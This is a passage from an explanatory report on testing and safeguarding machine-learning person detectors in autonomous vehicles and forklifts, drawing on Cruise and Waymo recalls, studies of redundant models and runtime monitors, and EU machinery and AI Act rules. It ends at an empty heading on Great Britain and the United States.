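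According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The report mentions no test of that situation before the crash. Afterwards, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the formula for clean runs, cars would have to cover 30 million to 300 million miles of ordinary driving to have a 95% chance of even one such collision. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take between 1.4 and 14 years to cover that distance, so broader road data would probably not have revealed the fault in time.

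A more varied set of simulated collisions would plausibly have exposed the fault. It would have been enough to simulate the car hitting people who were standing, falling or lying down and check whether it stayed put, without foreseeing that a Nissan would throw a pedestrian into the next lane. The simulations after the crash suggest that Cruise had the tools, although a fault is much easier to find once you know where to look. According to Koopman, staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian. He argues that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

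Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" to justify keeping the fleet running. That may have been true of this chain of events, but the heavy-tail argument concerns the total rate of all such chains. Cruise's software update addressed the chain that had occurred, and the company said that an updated car would have stayed where it was. The *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, including five collisions. Five collisions are too few to tell whether they came from a handful of possible hazards or from thousands.

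### Waymo's recalls

Faults found in Waymo's robotaxis in 2025 and 2026 involved much more familiar situations. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone on a freeway in Phoenix, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June, it had updated all those capable of driverless operation.

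The events in May may have been a repeat or something new, depending on how they are classified. If the category is "entered a freeway construction zone", the log has 13 events of one kind, which looks like a common hazard that the first set of measures failed to remove. The later events were a new kind if "ignored a closure sign" and "drove between cones" are separate categories. Copies of one system also aren't independent tests. Five cars made the same mistake on one day and seven on another, presumably because they ran similar software and met similar road layouts.

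Broader tests could plausibly have exposed this fault, though Waymo's report does not describe any earlier construction-zone tests. Road works are common, and many are planned in advance. According to the report, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A pairwise test plan with "lane closure" and "other hazard nearby" as factors would have included cases with both, though it would have needed many such cases to catch an occasional fault.

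Even a well-defined hazard can persist after a software update meant to fix it. Waymo's cars, for example, sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on. The company updated its software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers in such situations. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told regulators of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated its software to resolve the problem.

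Another fault lay mainly in how a car responded to a hazard it had detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo barred its cars from more of the conditions in which they might meet such floods, while it worked on a permanent remedy. More pictures of flooded roads would probably not have exposed this fault, but a simulated flood could have, if the test had checked whether the car stopped as well as whether it detected the water.

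## Safeguards for what testing cannot show

Waymo first responded to flooded roads by keeping its cars away from places where they might encounter flooding. Such a safeguard limits the harm from the model's mistakes, including those that no test has revealed, without improving the model itself. It also lowers the reliability that the manufacturer must demonstrate through testing. If a truck moves slowly, or has a second device that can stop it, the manufacturer may be able to accept a detector that misses one person in 1,000.

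| Safeguard | What triggers it | What the truck does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower operating conditions | A reading outside the stated limits, such as dim light | Refuses to reverse automatically | No sensor measures the condition that matters |
| Speed and force limits | Always active, or active when somebody is nearby | Moves slowly, and cuts the drive if it meets resistance | A heavy truck can still crush someone |
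| Conventional protective device | Any object in a set zone | Cuts the drive and brakes | The person is outside the zone, or dirt blocks the sensor |
| Redundant models | A detection by any one of the models | Brakes | Every model misses the same person |
| Runtime monitor | An unfamiliar image, or signs that the model is failing | Slows down, stops or alerts an operator | The failure looks normal, or false alarms make the truck useless |

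Morikawa and Matsubara sort the options for learned models into five safety concepts and link each to existing standards. They score each concept from 0 to 3 on development work, hardware cost, difficulty and work after retraining. A lower total is better, but the scores are rough opinions.

| Concept | Related standards | Total score | Work after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety monitor | IEC 61508, ISO 26262, ISO 13849 | 7 | Test the integrated system again |
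| Three or more redundant models | ISO 26262 | 11 | Test the model and the integrated system again |
| Assessment of the development process | IEC 61508, ISO 26262 | 7 | Assess the retraining process |
| Measured dangerous failure rate | IEC TS 62998-1 | 5 | Measure the outputs again |
| Proven in use | IEC 61508, ISO 26262, ISO 13849 | 5 | Retraining not allowed |

Only the first two concepts add anything to the machine. The separate monitor reduces the safety requirements on the model most, because it takes over the safety level that the hazard analysis assigned to the model. Engineers can then treat the model as an ordinary component, provided they have ensured that no single cause can disable both and no fault can spread from one to the other. If a laser scanner reaches level d by itself, the forklift's safety claim no longer depends on the camera's miss rate. The camera can still slow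 the forklift early, so the scanner seldom has to stop it abruptly.

### Limiting where and how fast the truck moves

Narrowing the operating conditions leaves fewer combinations to test, but this works only if the truck has a way to detect when it is outside them. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a check of this kind for a model that finds runways in images taken from landing aircraft. The stated conditions included clear daylight and a range of positions and angles. Only 64% of the images supplied for training fell within the position and angle limits, so the researchers removed the rest. Their check had no weather data, so fog would never have triggered it. Similarly, a light meter could be used to stop a forklift from reversing in the dark, but it would not detect a wet floor.

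Limiting the truck's speed is a simpler safeguard. At 2 metres a second, the truck had to detect a worker walking towards it from nearly 8 metres away. At 1 metre a second, it stops in 1.8 seconds, travelling 0.8 metres before braking and 0.5 metres while braking. The worker covers 2.5 metres in that time. With the 0.4-metre margin, the model has to detect people only from about 4.2 metres, so the manufacturer no longer has to prove that it can detect them at 8 metres.

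Halving the speed also cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. For a 5-tonne truck, that still leaves 2,500 joules, as much as an 80-kilogram person gains by falling more than 3 metres. A force limit, which cuts the drive when the machine meets unexpected resistance, can protect people from a light robot arm but would do little for a worker caught between this truck and a rack.

### Devices that don't recognise people

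A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever its beam hits, and the truck stops if anything is inside the protected zone, whether a pallet or a worker in a rain cape. The scanner's weakness is that it misses anyone outside the beam's path, such as somebody leaning out from a raised platform above a beam at shin height.

Light curtains work in a similar way, but across a fixed boundary. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, describe one guarding the open side of a small work cell at Siemens. When somebody breaks the beams, a safety controller sends the robot a stop command by radio, and the robot may not move again until an operator acknowledges the stop. The standard ISO 13855 determines how far the curtain must be from the danger:

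S = K × T + C

*K* is the assumed approach speed, 1.6 metres a second for a walking person, and *T* is the time the whole system takes to stop. *C* is an allowance for how far a person can reach in before the curtain responds.

The researchers put the worst-case *T* at about 1.1 seconds, but the largest values in their timing table add up to almost 1.3 seconds if the radio link takes as long as its watchdog timer permits. This raises the required distance from 1.76 to 2.04 metres, plus *C*. The longer time also matches their trials of a lost radio connection, in which the robot took up to 1.3 seconds to stop. A conventional device therefore depends on an accurate measurement of stopping time, which has to include the slowest case.

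### When dust blinds both sensors

Suppose the forklift's camera model misses 1 encounter in 1,000 and its laser scanner misses 1 in 10,000. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same person is:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million

At four encounters an hour, this is comfortably within level d. But suppose dust blinds both sensors in 1 encounter in 100,000. The truck then fails at least that often, so the joint miss rate is at least 100 times the figure obtained by multiplication. The truck now meets only level a, although neither sensor's own miss rate has changed.

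The assumption that the dust causes only a tenth of the scanner's misses is not pessimistic by the standards of machine safety. Ding and colleagues also assume that a single cause accounts for 10% of dangerous failures when they cross-check duplicated safety circuits against the standard IEC 62061.

Independence matters so much because it would greatly reduce the testing needed. To demonstrate a joint miss rate of 1 in 10 million directly, testers need 30 million encounters without a joint miss. If they could rely on independence, they would need only about 3,700 encounters without a miss for the camera and 37,000 for the scanner, even with a slightly stricter confidence level for each. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive a similar saving for self-driving cars and then question whether anyone can rely on it. In the forklift's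 case, 37,000 encounters have a 69% chance of including no dust cloud. Proving by testing alone that shared causes are rarer than 1 in 10 million would take the same 30 million encounters.

Designers have to use the design itself to argue that the camera and scanner fail independently, by listing everything the two share. Both need a clear view, so when there is dust, a pressure-sensitive bumper would add more protection than a second camera. They may also share a power supply, a mounting bracket or a processor. Both rely on the same brakes, and extra sensors will not help if those fail.

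### Two models with the same blind spots

A second model is cheaper than a second kind of sensor, but its failures are much harder to separate from those of the first. If each model misses a share *p* of people and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation between misses | Both models miss, if each misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million |
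| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |

If the two models' misses have a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect in a test, the pair misses 11 times as often as two independent models would. At a correlation of 0.6, the second model prevents only about 40% of the first model's misses.

Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations close to 0.6 between neural networks even when they designed and trained the networks separately, on separate data. Training the networks to make different mistakes could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving them different views of a three-dimensional object, to imitate different sensors, helped more but still did not make them independent. The experiments used small images of letters, digits and everyday objects, so 0.6 may be wrong for person detectors that rarely miss someone. The table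 suggests that even a much lower correlation would spoil the calculation.

Similar training data make the problem worse. If neither model was trained on pictures of workers in rain capes, both have to extrapolate from the same pictures of people in jackets, and they will often give the same result. If the same annotators left half-hidden people unlabelled, both models learn to ignore such people. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found that errors were substantially correlated when models had similar algorithms or training data, or shared a foundation model, which is a large general model that developers adapt to a particular task. Two suppliers could therefore sell a forklift maker differently named detectors that have many of the same faults. Some people are also hard to see, whatever data the models are trained on.

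Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) cites evidence that using differently designed programs can bring significant gains, though these are usually well below what would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Morikawa and Matsubara want at least three differently designed models. ISO 26262 treats three or more independent simultaneous faults as safe to ignore, and they suggest that wrong outputs from three models might qualify. They acknowledge a weakness in this argument, since the rule assumes hardware parts that hardly ever fail. Three models also raise more false alarms than one. If each model independently gives a false alarm on 2% of empty frames, and any one of them can brake the truck, the combined rate is 5.9%.

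*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that aims at level d, with two parallel channels for perception, computing and control. Such a design can keep working when a chip breaks, but if both channels run the same model on the same view, both will miss any worker the model fails to detect.

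### How well monitors detect trouble

A runtime monitor is meant to detect, during operation, when the model faces conditions it can't handle reliably. The model's own output seldom provides this warning. According to *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020), most neural networks have no default "don't know" output, and Mohseni and colleagues note that a network's own confidence doesn't guarantee that its failures can be predicted. A detector that misses a worker may produce no bounding box, so there is no low confidence score to act on.

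Dario and colleagues combined three monitors on their runway detector. The first checked the aircraft's position and angle. The second looked for unfamiliar inputs by comparing each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and variety of pixel values with the training images. The third compared the model's internal values with those from its correct detections. The model got about 20% of the test images wrong. These percentages follow from the published results:

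| Monitor | Share of the model's errors rejected | Share of all images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 21% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 20% | 19% |
| Model behaviour | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 41% |

Catching about half of the errors is only a little better than chance, because rejecting 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors. Only the third monitor did much better than chance, though the first is meant to enforce the stated conditions whether or not the model copes outside them. The model was still wrong on 18% of the images that all three monitors accepted. The researchers conclude that their monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

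The monitor for unfamiliar inputs did better on images that the researchers had spoiled on purpose. With the heaviest added noise, the model was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor rejected every image. It also rejected nearly all the images with light noise, although the model was right on 68% of those. A medium "frosted" blur, perhaps the closest to a dirty lens, nearly doubled the model's error rate to 39%, but the monitor caught only 16% of those errors. The blur hardly affected the four properties that the monitor measured.

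Predicting a detector's misses works better than looking for unfamiliar images. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor on examples of a person detector's successes and failures. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. At a false alarm rate of 5%, three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs raised that share to at most 65.5% in the images they accepted, while the trained monitor raised it to 84.5%. The monitor rejected many of the images in which the detector had missed someone, though it did not find the missed people itself.

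The gain was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, and across six changed styles, including cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, which its own results contradict. The monitor also runs a second large model on each image, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay this causes.

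Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, report the trade-off involved in catching more failures. Their monitor checks a detector that uses laser measurements from a car, and flags frames in which the detector has missed at least one road user. The monitor uses the last four frames, which worked slightly better than using one.

| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Good frames flagged by mistake |
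|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

About 15% of the frames contained a miss. At the 95% setting, the monitor would flag roughly 790 of every 1,000 frames, but only 145 of those would contain a miss. A forklift that stopped at every flag would hardly move. The researchers recommend the monitor as a lightweight extra signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism. For now, that seems the right use for such monitors in general. They could make a truck slow down for a few seconds or save images for review, but the manufacturer shouldn't subtract the failures they catch from the miss rate in its safety claim.

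### What a stop can cost

False stops cost more than time. Uber's fear of false alarms led it to delay its test car's braking by a second, and warehouse workers have simpler options, such as covering a sensor or switching it off. Suppose they bypass the forklift's scanner for 5% of its working time because it keeps stopping for loose shrink-wrap. During that time, the camera works alone, which adds:

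0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1 miss in 20,000 encounters

This is 500 times the joint rate for independent sensors and five times the contribution of the dust. A slightly less sensitive scanner that people leave on could easily be safer than a more sensitive one that they switch off. The truck can also slow when something enters an outer zone and stop only if it comes closer. It should record every bypass, and the manager should treat frequent bypasses as a design fault before blaming the workers.

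Stopping can be dangerous. A forklift that brakes hard with a raised load may tip over. A two-legged robot falls if someone cuts its power mid-step, so Ding and colleagues had theirs come to a balanced standstill under its own control. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot may have to finish the step first. The researchers cut the radio connection in 12 trials, and the robot stayed upright each time. By the formula for clean runs, 12 successes are compatible with a fall in up to 22% of stops. The stop also relies on the robot's balancing software, whose failure rate nobody has established, whereas an ordinary machine stays safe with no power or software.

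Engineers have to test the fallback as thoroughly as the detector, starting from the difficult situations in which the machine will need it. Cruise's car was designed to pull over after a collision, and it did so while a pedestrian was underneath it.

### Releasing in stages and using what goes wrong

Even a truck with several safeguards may have a fault that its tests didn't reveal. A staged release limits how many people are exposed to that fault before somebody finds it. If the fault causes one dangerous failure every 10,000 hours on average, 10,000 trucks would have about 500 failures in three months. Ten trucks would work only 5,000 hours in that time, with a 39% chance of at least one failure. If the manufacturer then expanded to 100 trucks for another three months, it could expect about five failures and would almost certainly see at least one.

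To find the camera model's misses before a dangerous failure, the manufacturer can have the truck save the images, the model's scores, the speed and the software version whenever the scanner stops the truck and the model has detected nobody. Annotators then identify which stops were for people and which were for pallets. If the model misses a person in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, ten trucks should record about 20 misses in three months, probably without anyone being hurt. Unlike many reports from shadow mode or ordinary use, these records don't depend on a driver noticing a problem. They will still leave out the misses in dust clouds, because the scanner failed to detect those people too. The manufacturer therefore also needs workers to report near misses, and someone outside the development team who can halt the expansion.

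Some of the missed people should go into the training data and others, from different sites, into the test data. The field failures are best kept apart from the representative test set because, like AMLAS's verification data, they include too many difficult cases to show how often the model misses people in ordinary use. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 also warns that reinforcing a model with the cases it meets most often can steer it away from rare but real ones. Every new version should therefore be tested on all the old field failures, including those that earlier versions handled.

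According to the same report, verification becomes less reliable if a model keeps learning in service, because its behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers examined. A forklift maker can avoid this by freezing the model on the truck and releasing updates as numbered versions.

### What to test again after a change

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | Misses and false alarms in every condition, old field failures, behaviour with the scanner and brakes |
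| New camera or processor | Detection on the new hardware, delay, monitor thresholds |
| Different brakes, load or speed limit | Stopping distance, and the distance at which the model must detect people |
| Scanner moved or adjusted | Coverage of the zone, false stops, causes of failure shared with the camera |
| New site | Lighting, floor grip, dust, number of encounters, and a set of staged encounters |

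When a machine has a separate safety monitor, Morikawa and Matsubara ask only for a new integration test after the model is retrained. That is enough if the scanner meets the required safety level on its own. If the safety claim is based on multiplying the scanner's miss rate by the model's, it also depends on the model's rate. An update that raised the model's rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would make the joint rate ten times higher, and an integration test with a few dozen encounters could easily fail to show the increase.

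A new site can invalidate the claim even if the truck is unchanged. A smoother floor lengthens the stopping distance, a busier warehouse raises the dangerous failure rate, and a flour mill may have dust clouds every day. The monitors need checking too. Zimmermann and colleagues set a threshold on familiar photographs and kept it for new kinds of image, where their monitor helped much less. A manufacturer can limit the trucks to 1 metre a second at each new site and raise the limit once local tests support it.

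## What law and standards demand before sale

Selling the forklift in the European Union requires more than a signed release file. From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and applies directly in every member state. Before selling the forklift, the manufacturer must assess its risks, show that it meets a list of essential health and safety requirements, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

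Under the requirements, manufacturers must eliminate hazards or, where that is impossible, minimise the risks. The requirements set no maximum miss rate and no minimum number of tests. The category of machine determines who checks that the manufacturer has complied.

### Who checks the machine

For most machines, including ordinary forklifts, the manufacturer does its own assessment. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. For anything in Part A, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated under EU law to assess products before sale. For anything in Part B, it must also involve one unless it follows harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the European Commission, that cover every relevant requirement for that category. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official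 Journal. Authorities presume that a product built to these standards meets the requirements the standards cover.

Two entries in Part A concern learned models. Point 5 covers safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Point 6 covers machinery with such a system built in, but only the system needs outside assessment, so the notified body does not have to assess a forklift's forks or mast. A safety component can consist entirely of software, but the term applies only to products sold separately. A detector that a supplier sells to forklift makers therefore belongs under point 5, if it counts as self-evolving, and one that a forklift maker develops for its own trucks belongs under point 6.

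The usual procedure is type-examination. The manufacturer applies to one notified body and declares that it has not applied to any other. The notified body studies the technical file, inspects a specimen of the machine and carries out "appropriate examinations and tests", or has somebody else do so. It then issues a certificate valid for up to five years or refuses with detailed reasons. It must tell the other notified bodies about refusals, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to find a more lenient one. If a later change could affect compliance, the manufacturer needs additional approval, so a retrained detector would normally go back to the notified body. The regulation does not define "appropriate", so two notified bodies could ask for very different amounts of testing.

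Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire. But their holders must still meet any new requirements that apply to the product, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). A notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only the new AI or cybersecurity requirements.

### Does "self-evolving" include a model that has stopped learning?

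The forklift's model learned from images, and the manufacturer then froze it. "Self-evolving" is not among the 38 terms the regulation defines, and there are reasonable arguments for and against applying it to such a model.

The narrow reading relies on the ordinary meaning of the words: a frozen model changes only when engineers retrain it, so it doesn't evolve by itself. Other passages support this reading. For example, the risk assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale as "an intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour, which suggests behaviour that changes after the sale.

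Intertek (2025), a testing company, favours a broader reading based on a system's capabilities, in which the timing of its learning does not by itself decide whether it is covered. It notes that the vast majority of deployed AI systems have fixed parameters and do not keep learning. Testing companies would get more work under this reading, but that does not make the argument wrong. The regulation puts a category in Part A if it poses a serious risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods of risk assessment. Both of these conditions apply about as well to a detector with fixed parameters as to one that is still learning.

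The narrow reading, that Part A covers only models that keep learning, also leaves Part A with very little to cover. Another section forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. Part A would therefore apply only to safety functions that keep learning but can't learn anything dangerous. Few such products exist, though legislators may have wanted a rule ready before they arrived. The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better, but the broad reading seems closer to the purpose.

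The practical effect depends on who sells the detector, because Part B separately lists "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons".

| Product | If frozen models count as self-evolving | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen detector sold separately to truck makers | Part A: notified body required | Part B: notified body required unless harmonised standards cover everything |
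| Frozen detector built into the maker's own trucks | Part A: notified body required for the detector | Not listed: the maker checks its own work |
| Detector that keeps learning in use | Part A: notified body required | Part A: notified body required |

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the regulation yet. For now, a supplier of separate detectors will therefore probably need a notified body on either reading. The choice of reading matters most for a truck maker that develops its own detector, since the narrow reading would let it approve, without any outside check, a system that people's lives depend on.

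The Commission has not yet settled the question. Its guide to the regulation will have a chapter on AI safety functions, which a subgroup of 41 experts was working on in late 2025 (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025). The editorial group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions", which led the subgroup's leader to write a base text for the others to comment on. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four other chapters on 5 November 2026. In October, the editorial group had not yet fully approved the AI chapter.

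Even a finished chapter would not bind the courts. A manufacturer launching a truck in early 2027 would be prudent to treat its detector as a Part A system, although this adds fees and delay.

### What the control system must do

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires every machine's control system to be designed so that neither a hardware fault nor an error in its logic leads to a hazardous situation. If a missed detection counts as an error in the logic, a detector that misses one person in 1,000 could not comply by itself. But where current technology cannot meet an objective, Annex III requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible. The forklift's manufacturer would have to justify the whole combination of detector, laser scanner and speed limit.

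The manufacturer must also establish the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. The ban on dangerous changes to settings applies to operators too, so a warehouse manager should not be able to raise the detection threshold to stop false alarms. The truck must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. Protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command. A camera covered in dust should therefore stop the truck, but only a system that can detect the covered camera will do this.

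Section 1.2.1 adds three requirements for self-evolving systems that operate with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The same dispute arises here, because on the narrow reading the duty to record decisions would not cover a frozen detector. If a truck hit somebody, investigators might then have no record of the model's scores. Even where the duty applies, the records are kept only so that the manufacturer can show compliance when an authority asks. The section gives an injured worker or a safety representative no right to see them.

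Two other parts of Annex III limit how far a manufacturer can rely on people. One requires the manufacturer to try first to remove a hazard through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risk. The other, on ergonomics, requires designers to reduce fatigue and stress by "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A safety case that relies on somebody watching all day for a rare missed detection would be hard to reconcile with this, and there is also evidence that people are bad at such monitoring.

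### What goes in the technical file

Annex IV lists the contents of the technical file, which the manufacturer must keep for at least ten years. Point (n) applies to autonomous, remotely driven and "sensor-fed" machinery whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data. For these machines, the file must describe the system's general characteristics, capabilities and limitations, and the "data, development, testing and validation processes used". Point (n) doesn't mention self-evolving behaviour, so the forklift's file needs this description whichever reading of Annex I is right.

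The wording still gives the manufacturer a lot of discretion, because it calls for a description "where appropriate" and doesn't require the images themselves. A file might state that the developers used 200,000 images from 12 warehouses and tested the model on a separate set. That could satisfy a lenient reader without revealing whether the same workers appeared in both sets. A useful description would list the recordings in each set, the results for each site and posture, every use of the final test set and any unexplained failures. The file must also contain the results of the manufacturer's compliance tests.

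National authorities can request the source code or programming logic of safety software if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand. The millions of numbers inside a trained model hardly fit that definition, and an inspector couldn't tell from reading them that the training data lacked crouching workers.

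### How machinery left the AI Act's high-risk regime

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest product requirements are for systems it classifies as high-risk, and these would have applied directly to many AI safety components in machinery. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records a vote of 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions.

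The omnibus moved the machinery regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, only the few provisions named in Article 2(2) of the AI Act now apply to machinery. The Commission must write the relevant high-risk requirements into Annex III of the machinery regulation by means of delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under powers granted by an existing law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the following articles of the AI Act:

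| Articles | Subject | What the requirement could mean for the forklift |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Reassess hazards throughout the truck's life |
| 10 | Data | Use training, validation and test images that represent the warehouses and people the truck will meet |
| 11, 12 and 19 | Documentation and logs | Keep the technical file up to date and save automatic records |
| 13 | Information for users | State the accuracy and the conditions that make it worse |
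| 14 | Human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach a suitable accuracy, maintain it in use and publish the measure |
| 17 | Quality management | Have written procedures for design, data and testing |
| 72 and 73 | Monitoring after sale | Collect evidence from customers' trucks and report serious incidents |

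Article 10 is the closest EU law comes to a rule on testing with varied data. It calls for data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must take account of the particular place and setting where people will use the system. Article 14 also calls for designs that help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Neither Article 10 nor Article 15 gives a number, so a manufacturer would still have to work out how many warehouses its data should cover.

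The omnibus requires the Commission to ensure protection "consistent with" the AI Act. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft yet. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this to four, so the Commission would have to adopt its text by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. Manufacturers will need the text much sooner, because collecting images from dozens of new warehouses takes longer than four months.

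### Which systems will the new requirements cover?

The new requirements will apply to AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system falls into this category only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product requires third-party assessment.

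The AI Act defines a safety component more broadly than the machinery regulation does. The component need not be sold separately, and it can be a system with no protective purpose if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that plans efficient routes for a forklift could therefore qualify if a bad route might send the forklift through a walkway. The draft guidelines count missed detections, false alarms, delays and gradual loss of performance as possible failures.

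The meaning of "self-evolving" also matters for third-party assessment. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that a manufacturer cannot avoid high-risk status by following harmonised standards and checking its own work. A separately sold person detector would therefore remain high-risk even if its maker could use future standards instead of a notified body. But if frozen models do not count as self-evolving, a forklift with its own built-in detector is not in Annex I. The detector would then apparently not be high-risk, and the requirements on data, accuracy and oversight would not apply to it in 2028 either. The Commission could still close this gap when it revises the draft guidelines or writes the delegated act.

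### Duplicate rules or missing ones?

The machinery industry lobbied for simpler compliance rules, and its complaint was partly justified. The machinery regulation and the AI Act define "safety component" differently. They also set different minimum periods for keeping records, one year for decision data under the machinery regulation and six months for logs under the AI Act. Two authorities could have reached different conclusions about the same detector. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component under the AI Act and the complete machine under machinery law.

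Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* sets out the objections of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), using the example of a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a colleague. ETUC argues that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The Act did let manufacturers combine the tests and documents required by both laws, so conflicting definitions are a stronger reason for the move than paperwork. ETUC also fears that the Commission will weaken the safeguards when it transfers them, and that manufacturers have no equivalent AI-specific rules until then.

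Moving machinery out of Section A explains less of the gap in binding high-risk duties before August 2028 than ETUC implies. The duties for AI built into products were due to start in August 2027, but the omnibus postponed them by a year for all the sectors concerned, so machinery makers would have had no binding high-risk duties before August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The machinery regulation also has some relevant rules of its own, including requirements for control systems and technical files.

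ETUC's concern about what happens after that date is harder to answer. The AI Act's requirements would have started automatically under the old arrangement, but workers now depend on the Commission finishing a new text on time. The list of articles to carry over also leaves out Article 26, which requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Machinery law deals mainly with manufacturers, so national governments may have to impose that duty themselves.

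In the meantime, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that their systems comply with machinery law. This option is of limited use, because Parliament postponed the AI Act's duties partly to allow time for the necessary standards to be ready.

### What the technical standards say about learned models

A manufacturer looking for a precise test procedure will not find a complete one in the main international standards either.

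The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers guidance, not binding requirements. Besides its usage levels, it divides AI technology into three classes. Class I can follow existing functional safety standards. Class II cannot follow them fully, but developers can identify extra methods to compensate. For Class III, no sufficient set of methods is known. An image detector based on a large neural network probably belongs in Class II at best, and its maker would have to justify the extra methods. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can set requirements that an assessor can check, but following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

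A learned detector would have to reach the performance levels of ISO 13849-1 like any other device, although that standard's software section has no requirements specific to AI. The two parts of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 cover industrial robots and complete robot installations. They set requirements for safety functions but do not appear to offer a method for proving that a learned model meets them.

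These ISO documents give a presumption of compliance with EU law only if a European version is cited in the Official Journal, and the European Commission can exclude parts of that version. In April 2026, the Commission was having about 670 existing machinery standards checked against the new regulation. It planned to add restrictions where a standard doesn't cover a new requirement, such as those on AI safety. A forklift maker could therefore follow a cited standard for its brakes and control circuits and still have to show, without that presumption, that its camera model complies.

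### Great Britain and the United States

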